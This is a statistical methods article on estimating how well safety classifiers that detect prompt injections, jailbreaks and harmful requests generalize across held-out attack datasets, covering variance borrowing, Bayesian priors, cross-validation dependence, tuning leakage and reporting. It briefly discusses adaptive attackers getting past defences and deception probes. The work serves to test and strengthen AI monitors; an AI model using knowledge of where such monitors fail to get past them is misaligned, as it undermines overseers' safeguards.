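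With one source, the term for the new test disappears and the interval is $r \pm t_{G_0-1}\,s_0$. Take a new classifier that catches 90% of the attacks from its only test source, which is large enough for item-level noise to be negligible. In log-odds, 90% is 2.20, and the standard deviation for the six attack datasets is 1.72. If 1.72 were exactly right, the interval would be $2.20 \pm 1.96 \times 1.72$, or 24% to 99.6% for the average source. (On this scale, the average corresponds to the median source's recall.)

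But 1.72 is an estimate from six sources, and the true value could be from 1.1 to 4.2. Replacing 1.96 with 2.57, the t multiplier for five degrees of freedom, allows for this uncertainty and widens the interval to between 10% and 99.9%. The prediction interval for the next source is 2% to nearly 100%. By comparison, the item-level interval for 90% recall on 1,000 items is 88% to 92%.

The interval also depends on which measure of spread one borrows. The six datasets have a between-source standard deviation of about 21 points, or 1.72 in log-odds, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.22. For a classifier with 90% recall on 1,000 items, if we treat each of these values as exact, the lower end of the interval is 49% with the standard deviation in points, 24% with log-odds, and 62% with the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation gives the highest figure because a fixed correlation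 implies a smaller spread when recall is close to 100%. A developer should choose the measure before seeing the result, and log-odds is the cautious choice here.

### Does borrowed variance repair the intervals?

Qiu tested this approach on real results from language-model benchmarks, not from tests of safety classifiers. The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turns 100 grade-school mathematics questions into 250 templates and fills in each one many times to make different problems. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer these problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from varying numbers of templates. The score was pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

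| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, item-level interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The item-level interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread of the scores more than triples.

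Qiu then estimated the intraclass correlation $\hat\rho$ from 15 of the original questions and measured coverage on the other 85. The correction multiplies the width of the item-level interval by the square root of the design effect, $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of problems per template. The estimate from the 15 questions was 0.74, so with ten problems per template the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. The standard error rises from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2.

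The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The pilot consisted of published results for ten AI systems, and Qiu tested the correction on 119 others, using 40 tasks at a time. The cluster bootstrap had coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

On the sets concentrated in fewer sources, the widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage for GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% for SWE-bench. The result for a single repository is less impressive than it looks, because the correction made the interval wider than sampling error alone required. It widened the interval by a factor of 1.57, while the standard deviation had grown by a factor of only 1.16.

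The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One possible cause is the pilot estimate of $\rho$, which was very noisy for this score, ranging from 0.00 to 0.61 across different choices of pilot questions. Qiu suggests that the formula may also omit parts of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, but could not separate the two explanations. Recall is a plain average, like pass@1, but the chance that at least one of 16 versions of an attack gets past a classifier is more like pass@16, so the same correction may not work for it.

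#### How large a pilot has to be

With 15 pilot questions, the predicted increase in the standard deviation for the ten-template design was mostly between 11% too low and 16% too high. With six questions, it ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for a new pilot, which is more than most classifier tests contain. Published results for earlier systems on the same benchmark can be used instead, with less new testing. For SWE-bench, three earlier systems were nearly as good as ten. A classifier developer could similarly run several older classifiers on every available dataset, then use the spread in their results to plan a test of a new, expensive classifier on only a few datasets.

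A new pilot may be worthwhile only if the developer uses its estimate repeatedly. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation.

Pilot and test data must also have separate origins. Qiu first split the templates within each difficulty level and found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data through templates at other levels. Splitting the data by original question instead left the pass@1 results unchanged but lowered pass@16 coverage with ten templates from 80% to 76%.

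A correction can work without identifying the cause of the variation. MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, has no sources, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When sets of problems came from only 12 of the 35 groups, the design effect predicted the increase in the standard deviation fairly well (3.14, compared with a measured 2.87). But keeping the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed was enough to restore the item-level interval's coverage to 99%. Much of the apparent variation between a classifier's test datasets could likewise come from different mixes of languages or attack types. If an operator knows the mix in its own traffic, weighting the results to match may remove some of that variation.

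### The finite-population correction

If a developer samples from a fixed collection of sources and only wants the average over that collection, the usual variance is too large. Every source in the sample is one less source to be uncertain about. For $t$ sources drawn without replacement from a collection of $T$, with $m$ of the $N$ items from each, the variance of the average is

$$\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\tau^2}{t} + \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{v}{tm},$$

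where $\tau^2$ is the variance between sources and $v$ the variance within them. The factors in brackets are the finite-population corrections. If the test includes every source, the first term is zero.

Suppose a developer has 12 attack datasets but can run a classifier on only six. When the developer estimates average recall over all 12, the finite-population correction halves the between-source variance. With a between-source standard deviation of 21.2 points, the standard error falls from 8.6 to 6.1 points.

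Without the correction, Qiu's predictions of the relative increase in the standard deviation were 13% to 21% too low on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% too high on SWE-bench. The errors have opposite signs because the correction affects both designs in the comparison. On GSM-Symbolic, the set with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, so its standard deviation was smaller than the simple formula implies. On SWE-bench, only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so a design with eight repositories included nearly all the eligible ones. Its standard deviation was 4% lower than for 40 tasks drawn at random.

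The correction does not apply to claims about attacks in general. Those claims also cover datasets that nobody has built yet, so the factor $1-t/T$ is effectively 1. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, defining benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions.

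### The Bayesian hierarchical model

A Bayesian model can express outside knowledge about the spread as a probability distribution. For source $i$, let $k_i$ be the number of attacks caught out of $n_i$, $p_i$ the true recall, and $\ell_i$ its log-odds. A standard model is

$$k_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \tau \sim \text{HalfNormal}(a).$$

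The last distribution is the prior on $\tau$, which describes what values are plausible before we see the results. It is half-normal, meaning the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, and about 95% of it lies below $2a$. The mean $\mu$ also needs a prior. Bayes' rule combines the priors with the data into a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior for $\mu$ is a 95% credible interval for the average source.

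The model automatically gives small sources less weight, but it cannot learn the spread from one source. If the sources are large and the prior on $\mu$ is flat, the posterior for $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\;\tau^{-(G-1)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(G-1)\,s^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

with $s$ the standard deviation of the observed log-odds. When $G=1$, everything after $p(\tau)$ equals 1, so the posterior is identical to the prior. The prior then determines the whole width of the interval.

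| Prior scale $a$, in log-odds | One large source with 90% recall | Six attack datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% to 92% | 72% to 86% |
| 0.5 | 75% to 96% | 61% to 92% |
| 1 | 50% to 99% | 53% to 94% |
| 2 | 10% to 99.9% | 45% to 96% |

These approximate intervals all use a flat prior on $\mu$. Six sources limit the effect of the prior on between-source variation, but setting that prior's scale to 0.1 still gives an interval less than a third as wide as the t interval of 42% to 96%, which is computed on the same scale as $\mu$.

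#### Priors in existing work

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a free software package for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. Its first example estimates a language model's accuracy on coding and reasoning questions, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the spread between the two domains. This prior puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. Accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, which is a standard deviation of 1.26 in log-odds. Two domains are too little data to outweigh the prior, so the most probable spread after seeing the data is about 0.35, less than a third of the observed 1.26.

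This does little harm to the estimates for the two domains, because each is based on more than 1,000 questions. But a developer who copied the prior to estimate a classifier's average recall from a few datasets would get an interval that is much too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues use a different distribution in the simulations where only their clustered Bayesian model reached the intended coverage. Each cluster's success rate comes from a beta distribution with mean $\theta$ and a concentration $d$, which gives an intraclass correlation of $1/(1+d)$. Their computation is simple:

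1. Draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts in all the clusters.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 pairs in proportion to the weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $\theta$.

Their prior on $d$ has a median equivalent to an intraclass correlation of 0.59 and puts only a 3% probability on values below 0.22, the estimate from the six attack datasets. At an average recall of 73%, that median implies a between-source standard deviation of 34 points, while the median of the HiBayES prior implies 1.3 points. The six datasets suggest about 21 points, so neither prior is a good default for attack datasets.

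The good coverage in the simulations is also limited evidence about the priors, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values of $\theta$ and $d$ from the same distributions that they used as priors. A correctly computed 95% credible interval then has 95% coverage on average, whatever the number of clusters. They also tried other distributions and fixed values for $\theta$, and coverage remained close to nominal. But they kept the same distribution for $d$ throughout the clustered simulations, so they did not test what happens when the prior for the spread between clusters is wrong.

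*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap on a benchmark for AI agents. The Bayesian estimates of the benefit of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Stability is useful, but it does not show that the intervals have the right width, because a strong prior produces stable estimates even if it is wrong.

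NIST fitted related models, called generalized linear mixed models, to results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They estimated variation between individual questions, of which a benchmark has many. A classifier test with six sources has far less data for estimating the variation between sources or for checking the assumed shape of its distribution.

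#### Showing sensitivity to the prior

Luettgau and colleagues answer the common objection that Bayesian priors are subjective by arguing that an analyst has to state the prior openly, so others can criticize it. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior and sees whether they look plausible. With the scale of 0.1, 95% of simulated sources have a recall between 88% and 92% if the average source has 90%. Anyone who has seen the six attack datasets, with recalls from 43% to 99%, would reject this prior.

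Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors on average performance, so that the benchmark results, not the analyst's beliefs, determine the interval. Broad priors work for the average when there is enough data, but not for the between-source spread when there is only one source.

With few sources, an analyst should therefore show the interval under several priors, as in the table above. For attack datasets, a prior with a scale of 2 is a reasonable starting point. It has a median of 1.3 and puts 95% of its probability below 3.9, which roughly matches the range of 1.1 to 4.2 from Fomin's results. It also helps to report the value of $\tau$ above which a claim is no longer supported, so that readers can judge whether a spread below that value is believable. For the classifier with 90% recall on one source, the 95% interval for the average source stays above 50% only if $\tau$ is below 1.12.

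The prior on $\mu$ needs the same treatment. HiBayES gives overall performance, in log-odds, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which favours values near 50%. With $\tau$ fixed at 1.72, this prior would lower the centre of the single-source interval from 90% to 64% and its upper end from 99.6% to 90%.

### Does the variance transfer?

Borrowing a between-source variance from an old classifier assumes that the new one varies between sources about as much. Qiu warns that the study does not establish this for any two models, because the intraclass correlation is specific to each pair of model and benchmark. For most SWE-bench systems, the correlation was between 0.007 and 0.073, a tenfold range on identical tasks. The pilot predicted the spread for a typical system much better than for an individual one.

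Fomin's two Llama probes show how much between-source variance can differ between safety classifiers. On the six attack datasets, the standard deviation of recall is 21 points for the probe on raw activations and 26 points for the one on sparse-autoencoder features. In log-odds, the standard deviations are 1.7 and 3.1, and the gap is mostly due to the second probe catching every InjecAgent item. Borrowing 3.1 instead of 1.7 would widen the single-source interval from between 24% and 99.6% to between 2% and nearly 100%. These probes share a language model, a training procedure and the test datasets, so the difference could be larger for another kind of classifier or a different task, such as detecting deception.

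Developers have to assume some value of $\tau$. A developer who reports the item-level interval of 88% to 92% as a range for recall in general assumes that $\tau$ is zero, which every multi-source result in Fomin's study contradicts. A borrowed value between 1.7 and 3.1 is uncertain, but much closer to the available evidence. The best pilots to borrow from use the same metric and the same general kind of attack. If there are several, the range of their standard deviations shows how far the interval might move.

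Some classifiers may be more consistent across sources than their predecessors, perhaps because their developers trained them on more varied attacks. A borrowed standard deviation would then make the interval too wide. A single good result could not correct this, so the developer would have to test on more sources to show that the new classifier varies less.

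## When the held-out sources are not independent draws

Every interval so far depends on the assumption that source-level results are independent draws from the population of sources the deployer cares about. In practice, the classifiers in a leave-one-source-out evaluation share training data, some datasets are closely related, developers tune on the sources they test on, and nobody picks public datasets at random. Most of these problems make a classifier look better than it is or its results look more certain than they are, but a few have the opposite effect.

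### Shared training data

Fomin's 17 results come from 17 classifiers, and any two of them have 15 of their 16 training sources in common. If the collection happens to contain unusually helpful training data, all 17 results rise together. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of one source-level result and $\kappa$ the correlation between any two. The variance of the average is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\omega^2}{G}\,\bigl[1 + (G-1)\,\kappa\bigr].$$

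With six sources and a correlation of 0.2, the bracket equals 2, so the variance of the average doubles. Correlated results also lie closer together, so $s^2$ estimates $\omega^2(1-\kappa)$ instead of $\omega^2$. Together, these effects make the true variance of the average 2.5 times the estimate used in the t interval. The table assumes normal results with the same correlation between every pair.

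| Correlation | Variance multiplier, 6 sources | Coverage of 95% t interval | Variance multiplier, 17 sources | Coverage of 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 92% | 1.8 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 90% | 2.6 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 84% | 4.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 62% | 9 | 38% |

$\kappa$ cannot be determined from the results alone, because a shift common to all six recalls changes their average but not the differences between them, and each study provides only one such shift.

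*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of this variance computed from the held-out errors is unbiased for every distribution. For leave-one-source-out evaluation, let $\gamma = \kappa\omega^2$ be the covariance between two results, so that the variance to estimate is $\omega^2/G + (G-1)\gamma/G$. An unbiased estimator has to be a weighted sum of squares $r_i^2$, which have expected value $\omega^2+\mu^2$, and products $r_ir_j$, which have expected value $\gamma+\mu^2$. To match the target, the weights on the squares must add up to $1/G$ and those on the products to $(G-1)/G$, a total of 1. But the total must be 0 for $\mu^2$ to cancel, so no set of weights gives an unbiased estimator.

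The bias can be large. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression on data with outliers. Covariance between folds contributed about as much to the variance of the cross-validation estimate as the variance of the individual errors did, even with 20 training items per fitted parameter. Splitting the same data again does not help, because the new results are not independent of the old ones.

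#### Is the correlation positive?

*Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) expects a positive covariance, since similar training sets should produce similar classifiers. But each source also appears in the training data for all the others, which complicates matters. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the two roles of an observation. Their theory assumes independent observations, and one can apply it to whole sources if those are independent draws. Let $a_i$ be the effect of source $i$ on its own result when held out, and $b_i$ its effect on the other results when used for training, scaled up by the $G-1$ sources in a training set. To a first approximation,

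$$r_i = \mu + a_i + \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} b_j, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}{G}.$$

The usual estimate $s^2/G$ captures little more than $\text{Var}(a)/G$. The t interval is therefore too narrow if hard sources mislead the classifier in training, but it may be too wide if they make good training data, because the covariance is then negative.

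Small training effects add up because each source in the training data can affect the accuracy on every other source. Fomin's 17 accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If training on one source typically moved the accuracy on each of the others by one point, up or down, $\text{Var}(b)$ would be about as large as $\text{Var}(a)$. If $a$ and $b$ had no covariance, the true variance would then be about twice the estimate. The approximation ignores effects that depend on particular pairs of sources, which may not be negligible with so few sources.

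$\text{Var}(b)$ belongs in an interval for a training recipe applied to some other collection of datasets. It matters less for classifiers trained on this collection, because the training effects are part of what the developer wants to know and largely cancel. O'Connell and Speiser describe earlier work in which an interval from the ordinary sample variance is valid for the average performance of the models fitted in that run. That interval may not be valid for the final classifier. In a simulation in *Cross-validation* (2021), the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the fitted model was below 1%.

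#### Corrections and ways around them

A popular correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. For $J$ random splits into training and test data, it replaces $s^2/J$ with

$$\left(\frac1J + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2.$$

Measured in whole sources, the test-to-training ratio is 1/16 for each of the six attack datasets. The correction then raises the standard error of average recall from 8.6 to 10.1 points and widens the interval from 51%–95% to 47%–99%. But it assumes a correlation of 1/17 regardless of the learning algorithm or how similar the sources are. It is also meant for random splits, which can test some items more often than others, whereas leave-one-source-out evaluation tests every source exactly once. The corrected interval is therefore best treated as a sensitivity check.

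For each source in turn, a developer can drop that source entirely, retrain and repeat the leave-one-source-out evaluation on the remaining $G-1$, and record the average. The jackknife formula applied to these $G$ averages estimates the variance from the sources' roles as both training and test data. Bengio and Grandvalet's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only estimators that use a single set of held-out errors, though the jackknife isn't exactly unbiased either. With 17 sources, the method requires training 136 extra classifiers, one for each pair of sources left out, which is feasible for logistic regression but probably not for a large fine-tuned model.

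Testing one finished classifier on outside sources avoids the problem. The training data are the same for every test source, so any chance effects they have are part of the classifier that the developer wants to evaluate. If the sources are independent, the results are too, and the ordinary t interval is valid for that classifier, though not for the training procedure that produced it.

The prediction interval for the next source is also less vulnerable to dependence between sources. If the next result shares the common shift, the shift cancels when the average is subtracted from that result. If the results are normal and equally correlated, coverage stays at exactly 95%.

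#### Single-class sources change the training mix

Holding out a source also changes the class balance of the training data. About 46.7% of Fomin's items are malicious. The share falls to 41.1% without LLMail and rises to 51.6% without OpenOrca, which is all benign. A useless classifier that used the malicious share of its training data as every item's score would therefore rank every LLMail item below every OpenOrca item.

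*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that real models do something similar, because their predictions tend towards the training average. Logistic regression evaluated with leave-one-out averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair evaluation gives 0.5. The bias also favours weaker regularization when developers use leave-one-out to tune a model. Removing one training item of the opposite class for each item held out fixes the problem, and raised the AUC of four published medical models by 0.005 to 0.021. Fomin's logistic regression gives both classes equal total weight in every round, which should remove most of the effect. A classifier without this weighting could look worse than it is.

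### Related and duplicated sources

Fomin also held out whole categories of datasets at once, so that the classifier had no close relatives of the test data to learn from:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in emails, tool outputs and other material (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
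| Benign text (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The figures in the first column differ from those implied by Fomin's main results by up to five points for injections, but the drop for harmful requests is far larger than that. AdvBench and HarmBench are close together in the language model's activations, so each is good training data for the other. Training on related sources can also lower recall. On LLMail, it rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also left out of the training data.

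The 71.1% is a reasonable estimate for another list of plain harmful requests, which would have two related sources in the final training set. For a kind of attack that the training data don't cover, 44.6% may be closer. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) discusses how cross-validation can be biased if held-out data relate to the training data differently than future data will. A wider interval does not correct this bias, because the centre of the interval is wrong.

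Duplicates have a similar effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of items were exact copies across datasets, all of them shared between all-benign datasets. If that is a share of the whole collection, it is about 11,000 items, or 27% of the five benign datasets. When one dataset is held out, copies of its items in the other datasets stay in the training data, although Fomin writes that holding out datasets eliminates this leakage. The measured false positive rates are therefore probably too low. If the classifier passed every copied item, the pooled rate of 6.8% would correspond to 9.3% on the items that weren't copied. The remedy is to remove exact and near copies of held-out items from each round's training data.

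### Choosing the independent unit

An interval can also be too narrow when sources are related and their results rise and fall together. Two datasets belong in one unit when whatever makes the classifier do well or badly on one would probably do the same on the other, often because they share a template, a system prompt, a set of original texts, or the model that generated the items. By this rule, Fomin was right to merge Gandalf into Mosscap, and three versions of one paraphrasing attack are closer to one source than to three.

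Datasets with similar content can give different results, as AdvBench and HarmBench do. Averaging the six attack datasets by category gives 66.8% for harmful requests, 85.2% for injections, 79.4% for password extraction and 55.8% for multilingual jailbreaks. The t interval from these four values is 51% to 93%, almost the same as the 51% to 95% from six datasets. The t multiplier is larger with four values than with six, but averaging within categories reduces the spread. When the right grouping is unclear, it is worth computing the interval by dataset and by category and using the wider one.

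How an evaluation is run can also make its results dependent. In the category hold-out, one classifier produces the results for every dataset in a category, so any quirk of that classifier can affect all of those results. Fomin reports a p-value below 0.001 from a sign test that treats 16 dataset-level changes as independent. If the four categories were the units instead, a two-sided sign test could not give a p-value below 0.125.

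de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, measure relatedness with a "membership model", which tries to tell the held-out source from the training sources. They held out 14 clinical studies in turn to test a model that predicts recovery from a type of brain haemorrhage, and its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If the membership model finds its task hard, the held-out source closely resembles the training data, and a good result there says little about unfamiliar sources.

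A classifier's ability to tell which dataset a prompt came from is weak evidence that the datasets are independent. Fomin suggests using such a classifier as a sanity check, but one succeeded on a collection in which leaving out one more dataset could lower performance by 26 points. The classifier may only be recognizing formatting. A more direct test is to leave out suspected related datasets together and see whether the results change.

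### Tuning on the held-out sources

A held-out source stops being new once it has helped to choose the layer, the threshold or the classifier itself. Fomin used the held-out datasets to choose the layer for the three language models other than Llama. The published results for seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama show how much such choices can matter. Average recall on the six attack datasets depends on who makes the choice and when:

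| How the developer chooses the combination | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance (last layer, end of the user's message) | 73.2% |
| Best average over all six datasets | 75.4% |
| Best for each dataset separately | 83.2% |
| Best on the other five datasets, then tested on the sixth | 66.3% |

Only the first and last rows keep the test source out of the choice. The last row, 66.3%, is 9 points below the 75.4% a developer would report after picking the overall winner. LLMail accounts for the whole difference. When LLMail is held out, the combination that wins on the other five datasets is the one that reads the activations at the end of the whole prompt, and it catches only 29% of LLMail. With six sources, one such failure can largely determine the result, so 66.3% is a rough estimate. It is also slightly optimistic, because the classifiers used to choose the combination had the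 held-out dataset in their training data. A fully nested evaluation would exclude it from that training too.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an upper limit on the bias from choosing the highest-scoring candidate. For $M$ candidates with positively correlated scores, the limit is $(M-1)/M$ times the square root of their summed variances. For seven candidates with standard errors of about 9 points each, it is about 20 points, which is too loose to subtract as a useful correction.

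Natarajan and colleagues were more careful, but their test sources were not entirely new either. They chose the best general-purpose deception probe using 50 examples from each of three of their ten evaluation datasets, and never reused those examples. The selected probe had a mean AUC of 0.721 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for the baseline. Because the examples were kept separate, items the probe happened to get right during selection can't inflate its score. But the selection could still favour a probe that suits those three datasets, so the average over the other seven would be a cleaner estimate of the gain on new sources.

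Natarajan and colleagues chose the best specialized probe for each dataset using that dataset's own test data, and they present the resulting mean AUC of 0.797 as a ceiling. They also picked the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and checked it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The choice therefore reflected more than luck, but because both halves came from the same dataset, the check provides no evidence about an eleventh dataset.

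The simplest safeguard is to tune on data that are not part of the test. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for most of their lie-detection probes using held-out examples from each probe's own training data. For two probes this would have selected very early layers, so they used a separate role-play dataset instead. Neither method used the sources on which they reported results. Tuning this way may pick a setting that works poorly on other data, but the test results will then reflect that poor performance.

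### A threshold that does not transfer

The false positive rates on Fomin's five benign datasets, which range from 0.4% to 17.4%, were all measured at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who tested on all of them except Enron would have found an average of 3.7%. At that rate, a firm that screens 10,000 harmless emails a day would expect about 370 false alarms, but at Enron's rate of 17.4% it would get 1,740. Each rate comes from a separately trained classifier, so part of the spread may reflect differences in how the classifiers scale their scores.

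A deployer can often correct the false positive rate after installation. If nearly all traffic is benign, a threshold that flags 1% of it has a false positive rate of at most about 1%. But changing the threshold also changes recall, and the earlier intervals for recall apply only at 0.5. Fomin's results at several operating points show how quickly recall can fall:

| False positive rate, five benign datasets pooled | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
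|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% (threshold 0.5) | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |
| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |

Fomin set the thresholds in the lower three rows using the same five benign datasets used to measure the false positive rates. These rates are therefore correct for that pool by construction but do not estimate the rate on a sixth dataset.

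The evaluation must treat choosing the threshold as part of training if the uncertainty is to include threshold transfer. In each round, the developer chooses the threshold using only the training sources, preferably by holding out each one in turn, and then applies it unchanged to the test source. The resulting recalls and false positive rates vary partly because the threshold fits some sources better than others, and the usual t and prediction intervals account for that variation. If the deployer will recalibrate on its own traffic, the evaluation should also recalibrate, setting the threshold on some of each test source's benign items and measuring performance on the remaining items.

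### Public datasets and real attackers

Even if all the sources were unrelated and untouched by tuning, they would still be a convenience sample. Researchers publish datasets that are easy to collect, legal to share and interesting to other researchers, and these rarely include confidential business documents or attacks that a criminal group keeps to itself. A t interval accounts for random variation in which sources were drawn from a population of similar ones, but not for the difference between that population and a deployer's traffic.

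We can't tell in advance which direction this error will go. Public attacks may be easier than private ones, because developers have had time to train against them. They may also be harder, since LLMail comes from a contest in which people tried to get past defences, while many real users copy an old jailbreak from a website. Fomin also notes that an unrepresentative collection can make results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

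A deployer can at least bound the effect of attack sources of kinds that could never appear in a public collection. If these make up a fraction $q$ of the deployer's attack sources, and average recall on the rest is $\mu$, then overall average recall lies between $(1-q)\mu$ and $(1-q)\mu + q$. With $\mu$ at 73% and $q$ at 20%, the range is 59% to 79%, even if $\mu$ is known exactly. If $\mu$ is known only to lie between 51% and 95%, the range widens to 41% to 96%. More public datasets would narrow the interval for $\mu$ but leave the 20 points that come from $q$. Only evidence from the missing kinds of source can reduce those, which in practice means labelling some of the deployer's own traffic.

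A deployer can test whether public items differ from real traffic by fitting a membership model to compare them, which requires no attack labels. This doesn't show how much any difference affects recall. Weighting the public sources to match the traffic also can't add kinds of attack that those sources lack.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose what to send after seeing what works. Even an unskilled attacker can try several existing methods and keep the most effective one. If ten new sources are exchangeable with the six attack datasets, there is a 10 in 16 chance (63%) that at least one has a recall below HarmBench's 42.8%, and that source may well be the next one an operator sees in quantity.

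A skilled attacker adapts to the classifier instead of drawing attacks from a fixed population. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each defence. Against such attackers, $q$ could be close to 1, which would put the lower limit on recall close to zero whatever the test results. No interval computed from existing datasets covers this case, because none of the data depend on the attacker's response to the classifier. Developers can study that response by paying people to attack the classifier, but the outcome will depend on how skilled those people are and how long they try.

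## What to report, and how many sources to plan for

The number of sources used to calculate a metric largely determines which intervals a developer can justify. In Fomin's study, recall is calculated from 12 sources and within-source AUC from only six, so the two metrics belong in different rows of this table.

| Sources | Defensible | Not defensible | What to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | item-level interval, for this source only | any range for other sources based on the test alone | the result with its item count; a range that uses a borrowed between-source standard deviation |
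| 2 to 4 | t interval, though usually too wide to be useful | any bootstrap over sources; a cluster-robust standard error with the multiplier 1.96 | every result; the t interval, or one with a borrowed standard deviation |
| 5 to 9 | t interval; normal prediction interval; adjusted Wilson interval for proportions | any bootstrap over sources on its own | every result; t interval; prediction interval; worst source |
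| 10 to 19 | the same, plus bootstrap-t and expanded percentiles | percentile or BCa bootstrap on its own | the same |
| 20 or more | the same, plus the cluster bootstrap if sources are similar in size and results are not strongly skewed | item-level interval as a range for other sources | the same, with the worst source as a 95% bound |

### Which boundaries are arithmetic

A standard deviation requires at least two sources, but setting a threshold at five is a convention. The half-width of the t interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two sources, 2.5 with three, 1.6 with four and 1.2 with five, and the point where it becomes useful is a matter of taste. At least six sources are needed for the sign-flip test to give a p-value below 5%, and for a percentile bootstrap interval for the mean to reach 95% coverage if results are symmetric.

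Nothing changes suddenly at ten sources, and the boundary at 20 is also mostly a convention, though a common one. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests language models on questions with misleading context, includes a model in its statistical inference only if the relevant results cover at least 20 source clusters. But 19 is an exact threshold, because it is the smallest number of sources for which the worst result is a 95% lower bound for the next source.

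A high count of datasets can also be misleading, because the row for a pooled figure depends on the effective number of sources. The six attack datasets have an effective number of 2.6, so their pooled recall belongs in the second row. Closely related datasets should count as one.

### A checklist from medicine

Medical statisticians have already written most of the list of what to report. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, explain TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for papers on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome from data grouped by hospital, practice or study. It covers reporting and does not prescribe a method of analysis. Most of what a safety-classifier report needs has a counterpart in it:

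| What to report | TRIPOD-Cluster items |
|---|---|
| How the developer found and chose the sources, and which ones were excluded | 4a, 4b, 10a |
| Why the test has this many sources | 5 |
| What counts as one source, and how many supply each metric | 10a |
| How the developer removed duplicates and set the threshold | 7a, 8d |
| The target: these sources, the average source or the next one | no direct counterpart |
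| Every source-level result, with its item count | 10b, 13a |
| The between-source standard deviation | 8f, 13b |
| The interval for the average source, with its method and degrees of freedom | 8f, 13a |
| The prediction interval or the worst source | 8f, 13b |
| Results with each source dropped in turn | 9, 15 |
| Where the results should and should not apply | 16c, 17 |

For item 8f, Debray and colleagues suggest validating the model separately in each cluster and plotting the results with their intervals. A random-effects meta-analysis can then estimate average performance, how much it varies between clusters, and a prediction interval for a new setting. For item 5, they ask authors to explain the sample size but note that there is no formal guidance yet on the minimum number of clusters.

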